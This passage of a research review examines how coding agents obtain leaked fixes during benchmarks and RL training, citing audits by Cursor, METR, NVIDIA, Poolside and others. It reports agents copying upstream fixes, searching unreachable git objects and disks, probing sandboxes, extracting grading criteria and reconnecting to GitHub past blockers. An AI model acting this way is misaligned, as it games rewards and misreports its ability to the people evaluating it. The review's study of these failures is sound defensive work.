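| Fetch upstream source | Astropy: correct a misleading error about a missing column | Downloaded the relevant source file from GitHub |
| Clone upstream | Matplotlib: keep hidden axis labels hidden after clearing a chart | Copied the project's latest repository and read the relevant file |
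| Look up a solution | Django: make a form field respect its required parts | Read the change history of the bug's ticket |
| Probe versions | Sphinx: remove a wrong return type from generated documentation | Asked the package index which releases of Sphinx existed |

Each case comes from a single attempt, so the table can't be used to judge how common the patterns are. The Sphinx case is also weaker than the others because a list of releases contains no code. The report treats the request for that list as a step towards copying a fix, and the agent's reasoning supports that reading, as it included "The issue is likely fixed in later versions."

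The pytest case shows why it is hard to block only part of the network. An agent may have good reason to install packages, but the package index that supplies them also supplies newer releases of the project the agent is supposed to repair. CAISI left internet access on in its SWE-bench evaluations so that agents could install packages, and found that OpenAI's o3 had used it to read newer versions of the code. Agents can also find the task itself online, and Jain reports that one found a web page with a copy of SWE-bench, including the hidden tests and the reference solution.

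The same fix is often available both in the local commit history and online, so a builder who closes one of these routes still leaves the other open. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), which uses a language model to detect these exploits, classifies searching for later commits already on the disk separately from fetching the upstream repository.

After Zarov and colleagues removed later history from the OpenSWE tasks, they audited 66 sessions and found that agents had fetched the repository or the text of the fix from GitHub in 24 of them (36%). Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as task difficulty. But if agents looked for the fix mainly when a task was hard, the comparison understates how much the fix helped. In SWE-rebench V2, fetches over the network accounted for 11 of the 19 attempts that earned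 a full reward.

Poolside had a similar experience when Adams and colleagues removed the later history from their images and then tried blocking GitHub. Blocking it was awkward because setup and grading needed the site, and the team wanted agents to be able to read the source code of dependencies. Agents then looked for solutions in package registries, web archives and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Some of these attempts failed.

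Even a short list of approved sites can include the answer. The public service that distributes packages for the Go programming language will supply any later commit of a project as if it were a release. Forks (copies of the project under other owners' names) carry the same release tags as the original. Zarov and colleagues therefore had to block the task's project and its forks by name before allowing access to the rest of the service.

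### Clues of time

Some traces contain no part of the answer but reveal that one exists. Jain describes a task from SWE-bench Multilingual based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing JSON data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container. The image was built after the bug was fixed, so the installed copy was newer than the task's code and worked correctly. The agent inferred that the problem had already been solved and began to search for the fix.

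This kind of clue arises whenever a builder combines old source code with current software. A package manager normally installs the latest version it has, unless the builder asks for an older one. An agent could also run the newer program on any input to see the correct output, much as the agent in the compiler task did with gcc.

Outside coding, an environment can leak its answer through data from too late a date. Zarov and colleagues trained on forecasting and trading tasks, where any data from after the agent's first decision gives away part of the outcome. The model can also remember outcomes from its original training data. Its bets on historical cricket matches won 61.8% of the time, while the market's odds implied 57.5%, which could mean that it remembered some of the results.

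Coding models may remember fixes in the same way, since public repositories are a common source of training data. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes memorised fixes from leaks in the environment, because an agent with access to later commits can read a fix that the model never memorised. Removing files or blocking websites does not stop a model from using an answer it has memorised. Zarov and colleagues altered historical storm records for a catastrophe insurance simulator so that the model could not recognise the season.

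## When is recovering code cheating, and when is it ordinary engineering?

Researchers who audit coding agents disagree about whether using a memorised fix is cheating. Gui counts it as honest work, because the knowledge was already in the model when the attempt began. *Shortcutting the Fix* counts it as an exploit once the agent writes code from memory, but not if the agent only speculates about what the upstream code looks like.

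Their rules for version history are more alike. Both let the agent read history up to the base commit, as programmers do to understand why code is the way it is. Both count a deliberate search for later commits as cheating. Gui makes an exception for routine commands that list every branch, even if the list includes later commits, because the agent wasn't looking for them. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures cheating by AI agents, similarly excuses an agent that sees a fix by accident and doesn't use it. It counts a deliberate search for an existing fix as cheating even if the search fails.

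Gui also ranks offences by severity. Looking for the fix in later commits or branches is low severity. Searching Git's raw storage for objects that no reference points to is high. Searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests is critical, and so is probing the limits of the sandbox. The scale measures how far the agent strayed from what an engineer could legitimately reach, not how much of the answer it obtained, so searching the disk and finding nothing ranks as worse than copying a complete fix from a later branch. The ranking makes sense as a safety warning, since the same search on a developer's own machine could reach passwords and other projects, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent earned a particular reward.

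### Where the fault lies

One position is that the fault lies in the environment, because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns reward. The developers chose the reward and left the old code on the disk, and often their instructions don't rule out using it. The standard prompt tested in *Shortcutting the Fix*, for example, neither allows nor forbids fetching a solution from elsewhere. Recovering old code is also frequently the right thing to do, and an agent that refused to look for it would be a worse engineer. If a colleague had deleted the duration function by accident, a programmer should restore it from Git rather than spend an afternoon writing it again.

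The argument that the reward defines the task is too permissive. It implies that no way of earning the reward can be wrong, even writing a passing score into the grader's own file.

Others fault the agent's behaviour because it departed from an intent the agent could recognise. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an early system that steered a boat in circles to collect bonus items instead of finishing a race. That system had only a score to guide it, whereas a coding agent has a task description in ordinary language and training data full of examples of what people mean when they ask someone to implement a feature. This position requires only that the agent could have predicted that the person who set the task would object, not that the agent is conscious. If this view is right, cleaning up one environment doesn't fix the underlying problem, and the agent may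 take similar shortcuts when it works for users. Evidence for this view is hard to find, because a command rarely shows why the agent ran it.

On a third view, the conduct is neutral and only its effect on the score matters. In evaluations, CAISI, the centre at NIST, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no explicit rule and regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, an implicit one. Such a solution stops the score from measuring what it was meant to measure and makes comparisons unfair to models that keep to the intent. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, likewise define specification gaming by the score and by what developers or users intended, so their definition doesn't depend on what the model knew. An agent that stumbles on the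 fix in an ordinary log has done nothing blameworthy, but its score still reveals little about how well it can program.

CAISI restricts this argument to measurement and calls a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions a separate and important issue. In training, the two issues are harder to separate. Suppose one agent comes across the duration function while reading a log, and another searches the whole disk for it. Their rewards are equally misleading, but the update reinforces the ordinary habit of reading logs in the first agent and searching for leaked answers in the second.

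These positions conflict less than they seem to because they apply to different decisions. Developers should close a leak whatever the agent's reasons for using it. They should discard a reward if it no longer reflects the skill they wanted to train. Only the decision to penalise the agent depends on whether it could have known not to use the leak.

### The same command in different tasks

In one of Gui's tasks, the configuration script for FFmpeg, a video-processing program, failed to link an outside library because the script contained hard-coded settings. All nine models queried the packages installed on the system. Gui normally puts such queries in the critical category, but here treats them as ordinary engineering because inspecting the system's build configuration is part of repairing a build.

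The exception seems right, and could arguably be broader. Another task was to correct a package dependency on Arch Linux, an operating system, and Gui's tables list package queries as hacking patterns for that task. An agent would have much the same reason to run those queries as in the excepted case.

In Cursor's Java case too, the bytecode contained the answer only if the task was to rebuild the library. The deleted Python function is different because it was deleted only to create a task that stands in for writing a new feature, and no cache could hold the signature of a function that has never existed. But the agent may not be able to tell this from the task description, because an artificial deletion can look just like a colleague's mistake from inside the container.

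In one case Poolside came across, an agent found code that had inspired its task but was not the solution. The task, path-tracing-reverse, belongs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Path tracing produces images by simulating light. The agent searched the web for similar problems and found the code of smallpt, a small path tracer, on its author's website. Adams and colleagues don't dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to ones that others have solved is a central engineering skill.

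They are probably right, although smallpt was closer to the answer than most prior work would be. Whether the agent cheated depends largely on how much of the code it reused, which Adams and colleagues do not report. Reading a published renderer to understand the method is research, but adapting most of its lines would leave the agent little to work out.

### When reverse engineering is the assignment

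Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) tests decompilation as a skill, although Cursor reported it as a workaround. Agents have to work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. They all receive professional tools, including the decompiler Ghidra, and nearly every attempt involves decompiling or disassembling something. Vals AI had the 19 programs written from scratch so that no model could recognise them from public code.

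*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) also gives agents a compiled program, but they may only run it. They must write a new program that behaves the same way, using the original's documentation and what they learn by trying inputs. The 200 originals include FFmpeg and the database SQLite. File permissions allow execution but not reading, so a decompiler cannot open the file. Yang and colleagues also copy only the compiled original into a fresh container, which leaves behind any build files or dependency caches that could reveal the implementation, and they cut off internet access.

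ProgramBench has the stricter rule because it is meant to test software design. A decompiled listing would reveal how the original programmers divided up the program, but running the program doesn't. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a page by Vetto, a company that builds similar tasks, reports that four leading agents spent 23 to 34% of their actions probing the original program. Submitting a thin wrapper that passes every input to the original would still be cheating, because the agent would have designed nothing.

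In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the models internet access but still told them not to cheat. A majority of nine AI judges flagged 20 to 36% of tasks for three of the four models tested, mostly because the agent had looked up source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57% of these models' tasks, so the rates are rough.

An agent can also start cheating partway through an attempt. In an example from *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to reverse-engineer a program from a 2023 security competition to find a secret string. It spent about 37 messages on legitimate disassembly. Then it recognised the challenge, downloaded the organisers' published solutions and read a script that contained the string, instead of finding it through the assigned reverse engineering.

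### Do agents know what the designer intended?

If agents take shortcuts because they misunderstand the task, a clearer request should stop them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an experiment testing this in June 2025, in a post mainly about OpenAI's o3. The task was apparently one from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, while keeping the resulting weights close to those of a reference model. The reference model is on the disk, so the agent can copy it and skip the training, which is a form of solution leakage.

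METR varied the wording of the prompt and recorded how often the agent hacked the reward. Rogero reprints the results:

| Wording | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the script to fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

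Rogero doesn't give the sample size. The rates are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 attempts per wording, and in that case 80% and 95% differ by only three attempts. The table therefore can't show that asking for the intended methods increased the copying, but none of the requests came close to stopping it. Either the agent did not see copying the model as contrary to the request, or it did and copied the model anyway.

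*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, helps to separate those explanations. In it, o3 hacked the same task in ten out of ten attempts, according to an AI judge that the author had checked on only a few examples. Telling o3 explicitly not to copy the reference model made no difference. Adding that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification cut the rate to three in ten. That warning added a consequence but no information about which methods were off limits, which suggests that a lack of such information had not caused the hacking. When the author rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, the hacking returned.

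*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, another replication, turned the task into a single question that asked several models for a plan and the code changes. o3 proposed a hack in 98% of its answers to the basic prompt, while Claude models almost never did. Adding "Please don't cheat" barely reduced the hacking, and asking models not to copy the weights also had little effect. Adding "Please don't cheat" and naming copying the reference solution as an example of cheating did reduce it. In a chess task from the same post, where a model could win by altering the board file, "Please don't cheat" lowered o3's hacking rate from 72% to 12%. Because the results depend so much on wording and task, a high rate under one prompt is weak evidence about what a model understands.

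Newer models may respond better to explicit rules. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, listing the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced the rate of attempted exploits by three open models from 59–91% to 9–14% on SWE-bench Multilingual. This gives some support to those who blame the environment, since the standard prompt didn't state the rule.

*Truthgate* (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, then asked them about their conduct. Whenever a model cheated, it admitted this when asked, but it almost never did so unasked. However, the models cheated by writing special cases for particular tests rather than by recovering answers. An admission afterwards also shows only that a model can recognise cheating when asked about it, and the model might not have made that judgement while working.

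### A test for particular cases

A developer judging an attempt can ask what the task was meant to teach, what the instructions or permissions forbade, and whether the information would exist in the real situation the task imitates. If the agent used recovered information instead of the intended skill, the reward is misleading and the developer should discard it, whatever the agent knew. If the information is normally available in real work, training the agent to avoid it could make the agent less useful. A penalty is easiest to justify when the agent broke a stated rule.

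| Case | Did it replace the skill? | Did a rule forbid it? | Would the information exist in real use? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a deleted function's signature in a cache | Partly | Unknown | No, if the feature is supposed to be new | Remove the cache and discard the reward |
| Decompiling an intact Java library | No, if the task is to use the library | Unknown | Yes | Keep the reward |
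| Querying packages to repair a build | No | No | Yes | Keep the reward |
| Reading smallpt | Partly | Not explicitly | Yes | Keep the reward unless the agent copied most of the code |
| Trying to decompile a ProgramBench program | Yes | Yes | Often | Penalise the attempt |
| Writing a fix from memory | Largely | Depends on the prompt | Not for a new bug | Discard the reward, and penalise only under a stated rule |

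The ProgramBench row shows that a developer can reasonably forbid something programmers do in real work. The agent can't infer such a rule from normal practice, so the developer has to state or enforce it. The rule need not list every forbidden source. CheatBench adds one sentence to its software tasks, telling the agent that the task is a work test for a job interview. This implies that the agent should work independently, but doesn't settle what it may look up. Poolside instead explicitly banned copying task-specific solutions from the web or from other parts of the Git history. Adams and colleagues argue that this ban makes it fair to penalise an agent that copies, even if the instruction alone doesn't stop it.

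## How often do agents take a leaked answer, and how much does it raise their scores?

Most public figures come from benchmarks, because AI labs rarely publish how often their models copy answers during training. Zhang and colleagues did publish a rate, 12.33% of attempts, but it covers only one part of one early run. Adams and colleagues at Poolside didn't publish a rate, but they reported that the leaked history raised their Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro to about 64% during training. That score would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team suspected a reward hack partly because the model's scores on other benchmarks didn't rise in the same way.

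Benchmark tasks have the same form as training tasks, but benchmarks test models after training. Their results show whether a model tends to take leaked answers, and are only indirect evidence of how often training rewarded it for doing so.

### Cursor's audit

The most detailed figures are in Jain's June 2026 post for Cursor. Cursor had an AI agent audit 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" effort setting, apparently one for each of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. For each attempt, the auditor had to decide whether the agent had retrieved the known fix or derived one. It received the problem statement and the full trajectory but not the test result, so the result could not influence its judgement.

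The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected source file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the Git history that came with the task and took the fix from a later commit. Jain does not report how accurate the auditor was. Jain also does not report how many failed attempts had retrieved a fix, which would help show how reliably a copied fix passes.

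Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. It deletes the Git history before the agent starts, puts the code in a new repository with a single commit, and restores the history only for scoring. It also blocks network access, except to a list of package registries the agent may need to install dependencies. The table shows the scores Jain gives for both harnesses.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference in points |
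|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The older Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro. Because some models lost much more than others, the strict harness changed their rankings. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth in the standard harness to last in the strict one, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth.

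Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding model that competes with Opus, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. However, the score of Cursor's own model fell the most in the study, and Jain writes that the company does not treat Composer's standard SWE-Bench Pro score as reliable. Researchers elsewhere have found effects of about the same size.

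### How many of the copied fixes did the agent need?

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were retrieved, it may seem odd that closing the routes cost it only 14 points. The retrieved successes made up about 55 points of its score:

$$0.63 \times 87.1 \approx 54.9$$

Had all of them turned into failures, the score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell to 73.0%. Assuming that the other successes stayed successes and the failures stayed failures, the share of retrieved successes that the model could also achieve in the strict harness was

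$$\frac{73.0 - (87.1 - 54.9)}{54.9} \approx 0.74$$

On this estimate, Opus 4.8 could probably have worked out the fix itself in roughly three-quarters of the cases where it looked one up, so copying only sometimes turned a fail into a pass.

The estimate is rough because the strict harness removes more than the leaks. It also removes the project's past history and online documentation, which programmers use all the time, and the model may have solved fewer tasks legitimately without them. In that case, the leaks added less than 14 points. But some of the successes counted in the 73% may also be recovered answers, since the model could still use its memory and the permitted package registries.

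*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, reports a similar comparison. An unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them (68%). The 114 it no longer solved are about 16% of the 731 tasks, close to Cursor's 14 points.

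They also cite a result from *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same benchmark by Zheng and colleagues (2026), who blocked code-hosting sites and hid leftover test files. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Some results change between runs by chance, but chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it can't explain most of the 186. The net loss of 171 passes would be 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks. That is a larger drop than in the other two studies, perhaps partly because this model could no longer read the tests either.

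The 14-point error matters most when comparing models on a benchmark, but in a training run the 63% would matter more, because the update would also reinforce the lookups the agent didn't need.

### Open models with and without a network

*Shortcutting the Fix*, a paper from NVIDIA, measured the same effect in open-weight models. Three models each attempted all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual three times. The researchers had removed later commits from the containers, so the remaining sources of leaked answers were mainly the network and the model's memory. The same three models then judged every trajectory, including their own, and a majority vote decided whether the agent had attempted an exploit and whether the attempt had helped it.

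With the standard prompt and an open network, the judges found attempted exploits in 61 to 90% of trajectories and successful ones in 44 to 79%. The researchers then repeated the runs with the network off, and again with the network on but a prompt forbidding outside solutions.

| Model | Solved, standard prompt and network on | Solved with help from an exploit | Solved, network off | Solved, network on but outside solutions forbidden |
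|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 35.7% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 63.9% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 72.1% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

All figures are shares of all attempts. For Qwen's model, four of five successes involved an exploit, but turning off the network lowered its score by only 12.7 points. The same calculation as for Opus 4.8 suggests these models could have solved 74 to 82% of the tasks concerned without the network.

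Blocking the network and forbidding outside solutions in the prompt lowered the scores by similar amounts. Blocking the network also removes access to documentation and packages, which the prompt leaves available. Since the scores were nearly the same either way, losing the legitimate uses of the network probably had little effect on these agents' performance.

With the network off, the judges still found attempts in 59 to 91% of trajectories, though none obtained anything from upstream. They concluded that the agent had successfully used a remembered fix in 23 to 34% of these offline trajectories, up from 13 to 21% with the network on. These verdicts are less certain than those about downloads, because judges can recognise the use of memory only from what the agent writes in its reasoning. If a prompt forbids recalling upstream code, an agent could keep using remembered code but stop mentioning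 it.

The researchers also ran the models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that its makers describe as original. Exploit attempts were almost as common there, at 56 to 89% of trajectories, but only 3 to 8% of trajectories both used an exploit successfully and solved the task, probably because there was less to find. How often an agent searches is therefore a poor guide to how much its score is inflated. The inflation depends on whether the answer is available and whether the agent needs it.

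Two of the researchers checked the judges by reading 400 of the Qwen model's trajectories. They agreed with the judges about attempts in 87.8% of cases and about successes in 82.3%. Agreement was highest under the standard prompt with the network on. When the prompt forbade outside solutions and the network stayed on, the researchers found successful exploits in 33% of trajectories, while the judges found them in only 10%. By the researchers' count, forbidding outside solutions still greatly reduced the rate, from 88% under the standard prompt, but by less than the judges' figures suggest. The sample favoured tasks on which results differed between conditions, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark.

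### Searching when there is nothing to find

Gui tested agents in a setting where they could not copy a leaked answer. The study covered eight models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and other Chinese developers, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Each of the nine models made three attempts at each of 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers), for a total of 540 attempts. The tasks came from a private training pipeline and shared no problems with the public benchmarks. Gui blocked the network, removed later commits and let agents read files but not change them. The study therefore measures how often agents look for a leaked answer, but not how much finding one would raise their scores.

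Nearly every model searched for a leaked answer. In the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, the eight models showed suspicious behaviour in 42 of 80 model-task pairs, excluding the package queries that Gui excuses in the build-repair task. Gui lists behaviour seen in any of a model's three attempts at a task, so this count overstates the rate per attempt. Both MiniMax models showed suspicious behaviour in nine of the ten tasks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 showed it in none, although the newer Kimi K3 did in four.

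Some of these 42 pairs are weak evidence. In one, the only evidence against DeepSeek's model was that it had looked through the folders where a system keeps installed source code and libraries, which an engineer might also do to find a header file. Other cases are stronger. While working on a bug in Linux's network code, the same model reasoned that benchmark makers often clone a repository at the base commit and that the fix might still be in it. It then looked for unreachable commits, tried to contact the Linux project's server and searched the disk for a second copy of the source.

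Agents searched for leaked answers mostly on the harder tasks. No model searched when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice or to add one missing file-type label. Seven of the eight models searched on an LLVM task about debugging information, which had the most variable rewards. Gui measures difficulty by this variability, which is imperfect because a task that every run fails has none. But the pattern fits the trajectories, in which agents usually tried to solve the task honestly first and started searching when they got stuck. Hard tasks also take more commands, which gives an agent more chances to do something that counts as searching for an answer.

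An agent that searches for a leaked answer may still be able to solve the task without one. One GLM model recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug in its task and tried to download the corrected file. When the download failed, it checked whether the network was down and searched the repository for later commits. Then it worked out a fix from the code.

### The same model under different conditions

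In Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in most of its successful attempts. In 60 attempts in Gui's study, the only listed behaviour it showed was the excused package queries. Gui concludes that developers have resolved the problem in recent Claude models. Cursor's audit contradicts this, so the two results probably differ because the test conditions did.

The difference in network access can't be the whole explanation, because Gui counts failed attempts to go online, and several other models made them. The read-only setting may matter more. Gui's agents had to propose a solution without editing or testing it, so they could not discover that their fix failed, and a failed fix is a common reason to look elsewhere for an answer.

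The instructions also differed, and Jain notes that the model tried to hack the reward more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. Cursor's audit also used the highest effort setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the strict harness lowered Opus 4.8's score by between 8 and 9 points at the two highest effort settings and by between 4 and 5 points at the three lower ones.

The source of the tasks could also matter. SWE-Bench Pro is public and well known, so a model may recognise its tasks or infer that a fix exists. Gui's tasks were new as benchmark problems, but they came from famous public projects whose later fixes are also online. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time for Opus 4.8, so how much each contributed is unknown.

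Opus 4.6 shows the same contrast in a different pair of studies. Its scores barely changed in Cursor's strict harness, but Rogero quotes a May 2026 report in which METR, the evaluation organisation, found that the model tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. It used various elaborate methods to extract the grading criteria from the testing software, which is a different target from a finished solution. The studies also measure different things, since Cursor's score gap shows how much the model gained from leaks and not how often it looked for them. Even so, the small gap is poor evidence that Opus 4.6 generally avoids shortcuts.

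Test conditions may also explain why a newer model had a low rate. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts (5.0%) and downloaded the project's own repository in 25. The model was working on SWE-Bench Pro V2, for which the researchers had removed or corrected many tasks whose hidden tests required something the description never mentioned. An agent given one of those flawed tasks has a good reason to look for the original fix, so the repairs may have reduced copying. The newer model may also be less inclined to copy.

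### When the scoring of cheating decides the result

On most benchmarks, leaks shift a score by about 10 or 20 points. The effect can be much larger on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to measure this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same attempts.

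| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The estimate for a model this strong depends mostly on the longest tasks, and METR had no data for several of those when it left out the attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

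METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies that the task disallows, so only part of the cheating it counts is solution leakage. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR reports detecting cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, but does not give the rate.

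The usual method is to count each attempt in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated as a failure, but this probably underestimates the model's ability. If it resembles the models in the other studies, it could have completed some of the tasks honestly. METR can't tell how many, because the model cheated in the recorded attempts.

OpenAI had a legal right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

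### Do stronger models do it more often?

Some evidence suggests that newer, more capable models take leaked answers more often. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual at maximum effort, scores in the two harnesses differed by 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, looked for agents that had solved the security challenges in Cybench by finding published walkthroughs online. It caught only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 doing so successfully. Both were among the more recent and capable models, and GPT-5 succeeded more often than o3.

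But the pattern does not hold across developers. Jain saw no such rise in OpenAI's GPT models, whose gaps were generally smaller. Composer 2.5 had the lowest score in the strict harness on SWE-bench Multilingual and one of the largest gaps. Rogero's review adds two benchmarks with conflicting results. In ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, more capable models cheated more, except for the Claude models, the family in which Jain saw the clearest rise. In SpecBench, more capable models hacked the reward less.

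The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. With about 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of roughly three points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also counts hard-coded answers as cheating, so these rates cover more than leaked answers. AISI staff read transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of the institute's published capability results.

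Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to take a shortcut, such as inferring the answer from nearby metadata. Among 13 models, the rate of hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1, an older model. Rogero notes Thaman's finding that some models that don't hack the standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions.

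Part of the disagreement comes from treating score gaps as rates of copying. A weaker model fails more tasks, so leaks can raise its score further. On SWE-Bench Pro, Composer 2.5 gained 20.7 points from open access out of a possible 46, the distance from its strict score to 100%. Opus 4.8 gained 14.1 out of a possible 27. Leaks therefore helped Composer on 45% of the tasks it would otherwise have failed and Opus on 52%, so Composer's larger gap doesn't show that it copied more. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 with the network closed, so even constant copying could add at most 0.6 points.

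Capability probably also has two opposite effects on how often agents look for leaked answers. A stronger model knows more places to search and can use files that a weaker one couldn't, such as compiled ones. But it also gets stuck less often, and Gui's trajectories suggest that getting stuck usually starts the search. On a fixed set of tasks, either effect could be larger, which may be why the benchmarks disagree. In training, however, developers such as Cursor replace the tasks their model has mastered with harder ones, so the model keeps getting stuck even as it improves.

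## What does a leaky environment teach the agent?

An agent that gets stuck, finds a leaked answer and passes the tests earns the full reward, and the update rule then makes the agent more likely to look for leaks on later tasks. We can't infer from the rule alone how strong this effect is in a real run, where only some tasks leak answers and honest solutions are rewarded too. A few developers have described runs in which agents seemed to look for leaks more often as training continued.

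### Agents that reconnected to GitHub

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the most detailed account. The team used reinforcement learning to train a specialist in software engineering, and later transferred its skills to the released model. The tasks came from real repositories. Before training, the team removed the repositories' branches, tags and remotes (the stored addresses of online copies).

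In the later stages of training, agents found other ways to get the fix. Some used `git remote add` to reconnect the local repository to GitHub. Others downloaded the commit history with `git clone` or `curl`. The team left the network on for legitimate uses but added a blocker. It rejects any command that contains both a repository link and a keyword such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, with a message that the action is prohibited. After inspecting trajectories by hand, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking.

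The report plots the model's score on SWE-bench Verified during training, with and without the blocker. With the blocker, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team regards as a new ability to work on long tasks. Without it, agents learned to retrieve the answer with various Git commands as the model became more capable. Rogero reprints the two curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating.

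The curves fit that reading, but they show only scores, which can rise because agents cheat more often, cheat more effectively, or become better programmers. The direct measure would be the share of attempts in which an agent tried to reach GitHub at each stage, which the report doesn't give. The new methods appeared late in training, which suggests learning. But the model's general ability was growing over the same period, so a more capable agent may simply have thought of more things to try.

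It is also unclear how much the blocker changed the agents' inclinations. A blocked command earns no reward, so training should stop reinforcing it. But the agents also received a message that the action was prohibited, and they may have stopped because of that. The rule also has gaps, since an agent that installed a newer release from a package index, as in Xiaomi's pytest case, would not need a repository link.

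*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, reports similar behaviour. During training, its agents used Git history to find the commit with the fix and downloaded upstream source code from GitHub. The paper doesn't report whether they did so more often as training went on.

### A few bad examples

Agents can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning starts. Developers often first fine-tune a model on examples written by a stronger one, keeping only the examples that pass the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a few of those examples contain cheating.

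Their environment is based on an arithmetic game. The model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, it can reach 21 from 2, 3 and 5 with 3 × (2 + 5). One file contains the problem and a space for the answer, and another contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can also pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original problem, and count an attempt as a hack if it passes the test with a wrong answer.

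They collected 16,000 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

Only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning, but several more did with it. Their hacking rates started near zero and began to climb within about 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both ended above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, so a small amount of contamination doesn't affect every model.

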